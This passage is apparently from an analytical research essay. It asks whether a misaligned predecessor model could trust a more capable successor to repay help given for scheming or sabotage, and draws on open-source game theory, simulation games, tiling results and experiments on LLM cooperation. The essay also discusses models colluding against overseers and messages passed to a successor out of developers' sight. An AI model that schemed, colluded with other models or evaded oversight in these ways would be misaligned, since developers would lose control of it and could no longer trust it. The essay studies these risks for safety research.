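Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots don't have to be copies. They still cooperate if their designers wrote them in different programming languages, or gave them different axioms that share a sufficient common core. This is encouraging for CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, which would not need to reason the same way if each could prove enough about the other.

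### When one program can search much further than the other

No real program can search through proofs of unlimited length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gave FairBot a budget of k characters per proof, plus an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs and used it to show that any two programs of this general type cooperate when both their budgets exceed some threshold, even if the budgets are unequal. If the threshold were a million characters, a program with a budget of two million would cooperate with one with a budget of a trillion.

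A weak prover can verify that a strong program will cooperate without retracing the strong program's search, which would be hopeless. It only has to prove that the strong program will cooperate if it finds a certain kind of proof, and that such a proof exists within the strong program's budget. That budget appears in the argument only as a number, and writing down a number n takes about log n characters, so making the budget a thousand times larger adds only a few digits.

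In Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, the deal failed because the more powerful agent worked out the prediction and then took both boxes. A powerful FairBot also works out what its opponent will do, but it is programmed to cooperate if the opponent will, without checking whether defecting would then get it a better outcome.

Critch's result has two conditions that would be hard for CoCo-R to meet. First, the proof length allowed for the opponent's code must grow somewhat faster than the length of that code. A language model's program includes its weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions, and the time needed to try every proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. Second, it must be provable that each program is fair, meaning that it will cooperate once it finds a proof that the other will. It would be hard to prove this of a trained model, because its code has no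 line stating the rule, unlike FairBot's.

Critch and colleagues describe this second condition in terms of legibility. The bounded FairBot cooperates when it can verify, within its budget, that the other program will cooperate. It defects against "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. CoCo-R might therefore be certain to honour the deal and still get no help, if the reasons it would do so are too complicated to verify.

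### Honouring by rule and honouring by default

Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They call the bounded FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). With large enough budgets, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. This is because the argument that two FairBots cooperate also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

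When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved it for programs with equal budgets, using the proof-checking language Lean. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC must be the one that defects, because no opponent can exploit it.

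CUPOD would cooperate here, but DUPOC could not verify that. CUPOD cooperates only because it has searched for something and failed to find it, and verifying a failed search can take a very long proof. Proving that a search will fail also proves that the axioms contain no short contradiction, because the search could derive anything from a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a known result that ruling out contradictions of up to n characters takes a proof of at least n^ε characters, for some ε above zero. The length of the proof therefore grows at least as fast as some power of the stronger program's budget, whereas checking that a program acts on a successful search takes a proof only about as long as the logarithm of that budget.

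CoCo-R should have a policy that CoCo-Q can check. If CoCo-R honours deals unless it finds a good reason not to, CoCo-Q would have to establish that a far more capable system will look for such a reason and not find one. A rule such as "if a predecessor helped on these terms, give it this share" would be much easier to check. A successor that reflects carefully on whether updateless decision theory is correct before honouring a deal is therefore hard to trust, even if it would always decide to honour it.

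This simple rule hardly needs Löb's theorem. CoCo-R acts last, with information about the help already available, so it doesn't have to prove anything about what CoCo-Q will do. The circularity returns if CoCo-R is meant to repay only predecessors that would have refused to help a successor they predicted would renege. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot behaves this way. It cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. The second proof requires the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because PrudentBot has to show that an opponent's search for a proof would fail. If CoCo-R were like PrudentBot, CoCo-Q would have to verify that CoCo-R's check of CoCo-Q will result in CoCo-R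 repaying the help.

Critch considers whether a FairBot has reason to do what its code makes it do. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Under CDT, each would do better to print "defect", since its answer can't affect what the other prints. Critch replies that no program can gain this way, because a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that is about to defect. In the same way, if CoCo-Q helped because it had a valid proof that CoCo-R would honour the deal, CoCo-R will honour it. CoCo-Q would not have helped a successor that might reconsider whether to honour the deal.

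A proof that CoCo-R will keep its side of the deal would settle the decision theorists' dispute in practice, but only if CoCo-R's choice is already fixed. If CoCo-Q is only 90% confident, CoCo-R can still receive the help and renege, so it needs some other reason to keep the deal.

### Paying to simulate the other player

A player can also learn what a program will do by running it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can pay to do this. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

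| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble does better by making it defect. Alice foresees this and walks out. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do.

This doesn't produce perfect trust. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and then Bobble could gain by making it defect. In one equilibrium, both sides randomise. Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble an average of one-sixth of $150,000, or $25,000, the same as cooperating. Bobble makes the AI defect 7% of the time, so trusting blindly costs Alice an average of $7,000 in lost savings, the same as a simulation. On average, Alice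 gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Walking out is still an equilibrium too, and gives them nothing.

More generally, if a simulation costs c thousand dollars, the AI defects c% of the time and Alice gains (25 − 1.25c) thousand dollars, so she benefits as long as a simulation costs less than $20,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition about ties, cheap simulation makes an outcome available that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

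CoCo-Q is in Alice's position, because it has to act first and might lose by trusting, and CoCo-R is in Bobble's. It would help the deal if CoCo-Q could simulate CoCo-R, but only CoCo-R can simulate CoCo-Q, which doesn't help. Suppose Bobble could simulate Alice but she couldn't simulate Bobble. If Bobble learned that she would trust it, it would earn $150,000 by defecting and $25,000 by cooperating. If it learned that she wouldn't, its choice would make no difference. Bobble would therefore still defect, and Alice would still walk out.

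Even the right kind of simulation might not be enough if CoCo-R can randomise. In the trust game above, a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers simulations that reveal only the probabilities. In its version of the game, Alice and the AI's owner, Bob, each gain $20,000 if the AI cooperates, and Bob gains $100,000 at Alice's expense if it defects. Alice breaks even if the AI cooperates about 83.3% of the time. If she is going to simulate the AI and act in her own interest, Bob can submit one that cooperates just that often, and she will still trust it. But she then gains nothing from trusting it and has paid for the simulation, so she has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

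Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the AI partially and the AI can't tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose that partial trust pays each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and moves $25,000 to Bob if it defects. An AI that cooperated less than about 88% of the time would lose Alice's full trust, so Bob has a reason to keep the rate at that level, and Alice makes a profit. CoCo-Q can't use this remedy, because CoCo-R will know how much help it received. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that simulating probabilities never helps when the simulated player sees the other's move before acting.

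That result assumes Alice accepts any offer that leaves her no worse off. As in the bargaining game with the weaker human, she might do better with a reputation for refusing bad offers. CoCo-Q could likewise refuse to help any successor that honours deals less often than some fair standard, but it would still have to find out how often CoCo-R honours them.

In another arrangement, someone else runs both agents. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that shows two agents a simulation of their own interaction before they choose. If there is only one simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are real and can safely defect. But the device could also show the simulated agents a simulation, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance of stopping at each level. Any agent is then probably inside a simulation, and if it defects,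 the agents watching it may defect in response. This is equivalent to an indefinitely repeated game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

CoCo-R might honour a deal for this reason if it suspected it was being tested. This would work only if someone could run both models and CoCo-R could not tell the test from reality. Kovařík and colleagues list the second requirement as a limitation of simulation in general, and note that it may become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable.

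### Telling keepers from breakers

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use FairBot to argue against relying on deals with AI. They consider a young AI that humans could still shut down. It offers to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future people would want if humans let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse.

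Part of the argument is that the AI probably won't value keeping its word. On this view, humans evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation was useful and an instinct against cheating was easier to evolve than careful calculation, and training an AI is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even if the young AI sincerely means its promise, the argument goes, the superintelligence would be like an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four.

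Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence could have a practical reason to keep the promise if the humans had been able to tell AIs that keep such promises from AIs that break them, and would have released only the first kind. Otherwise, the superintelligence can conclude that the humans would have released it whether or not it would keep the promise.

They compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that it works. If the salesmen can tell which buyers know about cars, they will bring out the broken ones for those who don't, so a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones can't count on the salesmen being honest. An AI may similarly keep deals with those who can read its mind and break them with everyone else. It could offer the humans tools for checking its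 honesty, but they wouldn't be able to tell whether the tools worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that two superintelligences could make binding deals, because each could understand how the other makes decisions. A predecessor model falls somewhere between humans and a superintelligence, and it isn't clear that it is better than humans at understanding how another model makes decisions.

CoCo-Q has some advantages. It may share much of its training with CoCo-R, so its own reactions to a deal are some evidence about CoCo-R's. It can also read code and research results far faster than people can. But the developers can test CoCo-R, inspect its internal workings and change it before they deploy it, while CoCo-Q has to decide months before CoCo-R exists. CoCo-Q may also be mistaken about how a mind like its own would reason with much greater abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this possibility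 even for an AI predicting its own later self, and CoCo-Q has to predict a different model.

The comparison with FairBot may set the standard too high. Under the accuracy formula in the first section, if the predecessor's requested share is small, its forecasts only need to be slightly better than chance. CoCo-Q's forecast would have to differ between a successor that honours the deal and one that reneges, but CoCo-Q wouldn't need to understand CoCo-R's mind in detail. Even this limited forecasting could fail, as in the used-car example, where a seller who knows what the buyer checks can make a broken car pass.

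Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. They prove that, in equilibrium, such a player takes its best action given what the opponent does. If every sign available to CoCo-Q is compatible with both a successor that honours the deal and one that reneges, CoCo-R would renege if helped, so CoCo-Q gives no help. Training plans and records of earlier models may well be signs of this kind. Tests have the same weakness if CoCo-R can recognise them, because it can behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere.

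Partial information can still support cooperation when it separates the two kinds of program. Duclaux and colleagues ran Prisoner's Dilemmas among eight programs that saw only imperfect signals about each other. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals were based on behaviour, no simulated population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, but every one did at 0.48. When programs required 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and when they required certainty, they needed full transparency.

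This supports the idea that CoCo-Q can work with less information if it can accept more risk. But both programs received the same kind of signal about each other, so these experiments don't show what happens when one side sees almost everything and the other sees very little.

### Replacing a simulation with an argument

CoCo-Q can't simulate CoCo-R, but this may matter less than it seems, because a short argument about a program can replace a simulation of it. For example, we can know that a chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves.

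Proofs also avoid the endless loop that begins when two programs simulate each other. Critch and colleagues argue that proof can take less computation than simulation, provided that the programs look first for arguments that close such loops. If both FairBots started their search with the proof that they cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. A weak program might rely on a proof that someone else has found, since checking a proof takes little effort even though finding it may be very hard.

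Payor's lemma, a close relative of Löb's theorem, shows how short such an argument can be. Let S be the statement "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we do." Suppose that a group of agents will all cooperate once they can prove S.

1. If it is provable that they all cooperate, then S is provable too, because S follows from it.
2. If S is provable, they all cooperate, because that is how they decide.
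3. So if it is provable that they all cooperate, they do. This is S, and the argument has now proved it.
4. They therefore all cooperate.

No agent had to simulate another, and the length of the argument doesn't depend on how long any of them could think.

Critch and colleagues imagine organisations using this kind of reasoning. Two institutions each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and each lets the other inspect its rules, staff and culture. They then sign a document saying both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The statement becomes true without a contract or enforcement, because reading the document gives each institution the knowledge its policy requires. Most of the work is in adopting the policies and compiling the records. Between the two models, though, inspection can go only one way. CoCo-R can inspect CoCo-Q thoroughly, but CoCo-Q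 has no inspection record for CoCo-R.

The argument doesn't have to be a formal proof. In a version that allows for chance, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Both then cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, or 80% if q is 0.9. Critch and colleagues suggest that similar results may hold for any agent that can reason about programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and account for the effort this takes. CoCo-Q could presumably do all of this. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, is more cautious and describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept within the source-code model.

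CoCo-Q can rely on an argument about CoCo-R instead of running it, but the argument still needs true premises about how CoCo-R makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people propose running an AI through a theorem prover without having a theorem that is provable and would show that the AI is safe. CoCo-Q needs a much narrower conclusion, that CoCo-R will return a certain kind of help, but it faces the same difficulty.

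### What the successor would have to make legible

CoCo-Q could reach that conclusion only if CoCo-R's decision depended on something simple enough for a weaker model to follow, though the rest of CoCo-R could be arbitrarily complicated. A rule that defines what counts as help and how much to repay might be enough, as long as it applies because of what the predecessor did and not because CoCo-R has failed to find an objection.

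CoCo-Q would also need some assurance that CoCo-R's other abilities won't override the rule. A model that can retrain itself or delegate the decision to a new system might follow the rule until an important decision comes up, then bypass it. Ruling this out is harder than confirming that CoCo-R has the rule, because CoCo-Q would have to show that an override will never happen in a system it doesn't fully understand.

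CoCo-Q may also have examined the wrong program. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might supply false source code, or change the code after sharing it. CoCo-R's developers could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, if they changed their training plans between March and December. CoCo-Q therefore needs to know about a feature that all of the company's likely successors would share, more than about any particular program.

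Being easy to read also has drawbacks. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom puts their own profit in a savings account and chooses a password for it. If the other partner can easily simulate this choice, they can steal the money, so the partnership never begins. If CoCo-Q can read a successor's decisions, rivals may be able to read them too.

CoCo-R can't make itself legible before it exists, so that would be up to its developers, who have reason to be selective about who can check it. CoCo-Q would need to check CoCo-R itself to rely on being repaid for scheming, but a promise that CoCo-R inherits only has to be checkable by the developers. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents as possible collusion against their overseers, and suggest controlling what the agents can learn about each other. A company could study how its next model treats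 promises and withhold the results from the current one. That would make it harder for CoCo-Q to count on being repaid, and the developers could still refuse to deploy a successor they expected to break the promises made on its behalf.

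## A predecessor that designs its successor without predicting its actions

CoCo-Q would have less to guess about if it designed CoCo-R itself. In Redwood Research's story, CoCo-Q already automates the company's software engineering. If the company also let it write CoCo-R's decision rules, CoCo-Q could include a rule for keeping deals instead of looking for evidence that CoCo-R has one. It still couldn't foresee most of what CoCo-R would do, and whether it would want to write such a rule depends on its own decision theory.

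### Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that a less intelligent agent can't predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do in a domain too complicated for perfect play. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them. So programmers who want a program to play better than they do have to give up predicting its moves. They can still become more confident that it will win while growing less sure of its next move.

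A commenter on the entry objected that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That would take far too long, so the principle is best understood as a limit on what a weaker agent can work out in the time it has.

A designer must therefore usually approve a more capable successor without knowing what it will observe, think or do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that models of self-improving agents should reflect this limit. They think expected utility maximization, the standard model of rational choice, does not. An agent using it would have to work out what a successor would do in each situation to calculate the expected value of building that successor. Fallenstein and Soares review research on agents that instead prove general statements about their successors, though they doubt real agents would rely entirely on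 formal proofs.

CoCo-Q may still be able to make a deal despite this limit, because it only needs to know whether CoCo-R will hand over what the deal requires after gaining power, not how CoCo-R will gain or use that power. This is like knowing that Deep Blue will win without knowing its next move.

### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

Soares and Fallenstein work out what kind of successor a CDT agent would build. In their example, the agent can rewrite its own code, which amounts to designing a successor. Events happen in this order:

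1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, the agent's code will determine what both copies do. If the agent leaves CDT in place, both copies will defect and it can expect a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it can expect a payoff of 2, so by CDT's own standard the agent should stop using CDT.

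If the agent misses this chance, its copies won't make the change at step 3. Each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, so it expects to earn 1 more by defecting. The copies want exactly what the original wanted, but neither can now cause the other to cooperate.

The same reasoning applies to other problems that involve prediction. A CDT agent evaluates an action by the consequences it can still cause, and these change as time passes. At any time t, the agent expects its later self to ignore consequences that it can control at t. To prevent this, it writes a successor that will always take the actions that would have been best according to a causal calculation made at t.

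Suppose a predictor will examine the successor's code before setting up Newcomb's problem. The code the agent writes will affect both the prediction and the successor's choice, so the agent writes a successor that takes one box. If the predictor has already examined the original agent, the new code affects only the choice. Taking both boxes is best when the prediction is fixed, so the agent writes a successor that takes both.

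Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that such a successor treats the moment when the CDT agent first wrote its code as magically significant. The successor takes a prediction into account only if what happened at that moment causally influenced the prediction. A prediction made next year doesn't count if the predictor bases it on a copy of last year's code. Any further agents the successor builds inherit the same cut-off.

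This account assumes that other agents respond only to what the successor does. If a CDT agent expected someone to reward a particular style of reasoning, it might write a successor that reasons in that style.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to show what the cut-off leaves out. An AI has become rich on the stock market. A researcher who is honest and very good at predicting AI systems has the AI's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to have it deactivated. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides.

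The AI would do best to modify itself to refuse. The researcher could deduce from the original code that the AI would make this change, so the researcher wouldn't release the virus.

An AI that started out with CDT doesn't make the change, because it reasons that the change can't help and might cost an extra $50 million. If the researcher's analysis shows that the AI will make itself refuse, there will be no virus whatever the AI does now. If the analysis shows that it won't, the virus is coming, and refusing to pay would cost $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that an AI certain that the virus was coming would pay $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher foresees this reasoning and releases the virus.

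Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't solve the problem if the AI still counts only causal effects, because its policy can't causally affect an analysis of old code. A UDT agent refuses to pay because it treats the researcher's analysis as depending on the same algorithm it is running. The agent loses $100 million if that algorithm pays, because the researcher then blackmails it, and loses nothing if the algorithm refuses.

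The CDT agent couldn't avoid the problem by rewriting itself earlier, even in its first moment, because its original code would already exist. Only the people who write that code can prevent the problem. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that developers can't leave an AI to work out a good decision theory on its own, since an AI that starts with CDT will resist some of the necessary improvements.

### Which deals the successor would honour

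Suppose CoCo-Q follows CDT and designs CoCo-R in June 2028. It doesn't need a deal with CoCo-R to be repaid, because it can write the repayment into CoCo-R's goals. It would probably go further and give CoCo-R the same goals it has, so that everything CoCo-R gained would serve them.

CoCo-Q might still make a deal with its developers. Suppose they give it something in return for a promise about how CoCo-R will treat people, and CoCo-Q values what it gets more than what it would give up by keeping the promise. CoCo-R's actions then depend on how the developers decided to trust the promise.

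| What the developers examined | When they gave their side | CoCo-R |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo-R's finished design | After June | Honours |
| CoCo-Q's code from before June | Before June | Reneges |
| CoCo-Q's code from before June | After June | Reneges |
| CoCo-Q after it had rewritten itself in January | March | Honours |

If the developers wait to inspect the finished design, CoCo-Q has a reason to design a successor that keeps the promise, because a different design would get it nothing. If they rely on CoCo-Q's older code, CoCo-Q's design in June can't affect their forecast, even if they haven't yet handed anything over. The blackmailer exploits the same gap.

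The last case differs because CoCo-Q had already replaced its own CDT code in January. The developers examined the new code in March, so they made their forecast after the cut-off, which CoCo-R inherits. CoCo-R therefore keeps the promise, even though the developers paid for it three months before CoCo-R was designed.

Developers dealing with a CDT model should therefore wait to fulfil their side of the deal until they have inspected the successor. But this removes much of the value of an inherited promise, which was supposed to assure them about a model they couldn't yet examine. If they can tell from CoCo-R's design that it won't keep the promise, they can also refuse to deploy it.

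### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

A UDT agent should have less reason to replace its decision theory, because it already does what it would have committed itself to doing. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove this in *Understanding Trust*. They say that an earlier decision-maker *trusts* a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves to keep them, so that the properties repeat through time. CDT doesn't tile, because a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem would want to change its later self.

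Their results, which they describe as mathematical sketches, cover two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. UDT 1.0 waits for an observation and then chooses the best response to it, although it still judges each response from its starting beliefs.

If the world responds only to behaviour, an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof compares a policy of rewriting itself today so that it will refuse a certain demand tomorrow with a policy that refuses tomorrow without any rewriting. The two policies behave identically otherwise, so they are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every later action in advance. Vinge's principle requires an agent to trust a later self whose actions it can't foresee, and this agent doesn't have to.

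UDT 1.0 makes each decision only when it arises, but it can fail to coordinate its decisions. In one example, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice was red with probability r, regardless of what it presses now, its expected payoff is 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) dollars for green. It therefore presses red if r is above two-thirds, although always pressing green would earn twice as much as always pressing red. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself as UDT 1.1.

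To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues have to rule out such traps. Their most realistic theorem assumes the following:

- Rewriting yourself to take an action later is worth the same as taking that action later without the rewriting.
- Each rewriting changes the response to only one observation and can't force further rewriting.
- The agent expects the response that looks best on its own to remain best when it considers both responses together.
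- It is certain that its later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, though it needn't know what they will be.
- It expects a choice made by this rule to turn out at least as well as the best choice it could have specified in advance.

The theorem is consistent with Vinge's principle because the agent knows the rule its later self will follow but not the actions it will take. But the last assumption nearly violates the principle. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

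Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Demski (2026), in *understanding trust project update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. It treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the original paper treated rewriting as a special action that always works. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge how well its later choice will turn out. If its estimate may be off by up to ε, its preference for rewriting itself is also at most ε, and under certain conditions the average error shrinks towards zero as it learns. One route to this result requires the agent to try every combination of choices repeatedly. CoCo-R may decide only once whether to repay CoCo-Q, so it would have little chance to learn in this way.

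### Shared beliefs and shared goals

Each proof by Demski and colleagues uses a single set of starting beliefs and goals throughout. The later self does what the earlier one would want because both judge the options using those beliefs and goals. They also want to understand trust between separate agents, but these theorems don't establish it for agents with different beliefs or goals.

Even two UDT agents with identical goals can disagree if they start with different beliefs. In a counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, the agent is asked to pay $10 on heads and receives $100 on tails if the predictor foresaw that it would pay on heads. If CoCo-Q initially gives heads a 50% chance, it values a policy of paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. If CoCo-R initially gives heads a 95% chance, it values the same policy at 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. CoCo-R would refuse to pay, and CoCo-Q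 would want to modify CoCo-R.

The theorems apply only to models that share goals, and such models need no deal. The theorems therefore can't support a deal in which one model helps another in exchange for a share of the gains.

They are more relevant to inherited promises, where the developers are the other party. Suppose both models follow UDT with the same starting beliefs and goals. If a policy of keeping promises looks best from that starting point, because it leads the developers to offer more, CoCo-R will follow it. Unlike a successor built by a CDT agent, it will do so even if the developers based their forecast on code that predates CoCo-R's design.

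### When the developers train the successor

The developers normally train CoCo-R rather than letting CoCo-Q design it, and they have little reason to preserve CoCo-Q's goals, especially if they suspect that CoCo-Q is misaligned. The models' starting beliefs would also differ, if only because CoCo-R's training data would be more recent and might include records of the deal.

CoCo-Q also loses its knowledge of CoCo-R's decision rule. A designer can be certain of the rule because it wrote the rule. CoCo-Q would instead have to predict what rule the company's training will produce, which returns it to extrapolating from earlier models. Demski warns, in a description of planned research on MATS's *Abram Demski* page, that intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise be robust, and that there are still fundamental unknowns about how one agent can trust another. (MATS is a programme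 in which researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety.)

If training produces a successor that follows CDT, the deal fails no matter how accurate CoCo-Q's forecast was. The earliest cut-off CoCo-R could give itself is its own first moment, and CoCo-Q had already helped by then. CoCo-R would see no benefit in becoming a model that repays such help, for the same reason that the AI in Retro Blackmail sees no benefit in becoming one that refuses to pay.

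Like whoever wrote that AI's original code, the developers can build in a disposition that CoCo-R would never choose for itself. They would presumably want CoCo-R to keep inherited promises but not to repay sabotage. Giving it UDT wouldn't guarantee this, since a UDT agent honours whichever deals look worthwhile given its goals and starting beliefs. The developers would have to shape those goals and beliefs as well, or train CoCo-R to treat the two kinds of deal differently.

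### When the successor knows more than its starting beliefs

Even a successor that began with CoCo-Q's beliefs would learn a lot afterwards. Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when an updateless agent should use what it has learned. The predictor's coin is biased, and at the start every degree of bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts.

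Suppose the coin lands heads on ten practice tosses in a row. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, or about 92%. With stakes of $10 and $100, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. Whether the agent should pay depends on what the predictor takes into account:

- If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the agent should use the evidence and refuse.
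- If the predictor sets the chance of the $100 reward by how likely the agent would be to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay. Refusing after any one sequence would lower its chance of the reward whenever the coin that counts lands tails.

CoCo-R might similarly discover that honouring the deal means giving up more than its starting beliefs suggested. If CoCo-Q knew how much a successor would actually have to give up and predicted what it would do in that case, CoCo-R should take that amount into account. If CoCo-Q predicted only how often successors would honour deals across all the amounts they might have to give up, CoCo-R should judge the policy as a whole, and might have to honour the deal even if this particular deal was a bad one.

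Demski and colleagues suggest a more general test. An agent's expected utility given some choice φ is the sum, over everything it might observe, of the probability of each observation multiplied by the expected utility if it occurs:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o).

The agent can respond to one observation in the ordinary way, using everything it knows, if that response has a negligible effect on the probabilities and on the expected utility after other observations. The choice to honour a deal doesn't meet this condition if CoCo-Q can forecast it, because the choice then makes the agent more likely to receive help.

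However, CoCo-R's greater knowledge could give it a reason to break a deal. Suppose it discovers something CoCo-Q never imagined, such as a use for its resources that means it would give up far more by repaying. If CoCo-Q's forecast would have been the same whatever CoCo-R did after that discovery, a policy of honouring deals except in that case attracts just as much help. By this test, CoCo-R should renege. A much more capable model could probably find some such discovery in almost any situation. If CoCo-Q realises this, it has to expect CoCo-R to find an exception, even without knowing which one.

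CoCo-R's starting beliefs may also be too limited to evaluate what it knows later. An agent that learns by thinking "observes" its whole new set of beliefs, so its policy has to specify an action for every set of beliefs it might reach. A logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished method by Sam Eisenstat for extending the inductor's beliefs to such long statements, but several other problems remain.

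That method concerns one agent looking back at its own earlier beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor, and so its own beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* suggests that a predecessor might then tell its successor which comparisons matter to the decision and what standard of accuracy its beliefs about them must meet, without predicting the successor's actions. CoCo-Q could leave such a message for CoCo-R only if the developers let it through or failed to notice it, and CoCo-R would still need a reason to adopt the standard.

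## How language models reason about and predict other models

The deal depends on how real models reason, which decision theory alone can't establish. Models have to see other models' choices as linked to their own, CoCo-R has to make decisions much as CoCo-Q does, and CoCo-Q has to forecast CoCo-R with some accuracy. Researchers have tested existing language models on each of these points, though seldom to study deals between generations.

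### Cooperation with similar models

Current models rarely cooperate when they know nothing about their partner. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models, with or without step-by-step reasoning, consistently defect in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma when they play only once. Many become more cooperative when they have reason to think their partner will choose as they do.

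*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, ICML 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. In controlled experiments, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves if they expected the stranger's choices to match their own. Their apparent special treatment of copies therefore came from the similarity they inferred between the two policies, not from the partner being the same model. This is encouraging for CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, which are not copies of each other. But the same instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. Two models that both try to reason well may therefore settle on different policies, whereas the argument for honouring assumes that they settle on the same one.

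A model will seldom be certain that its partner will make the same choice it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o, an older model, mixed the two actions at every score.

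The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest. They regularly mentioned their own payoff but hardly ever the players' joint welfare. As the scores rose, up to 96% of the reasoning also used superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners will make the same choice, so each should pick the option that is best if both pick it.

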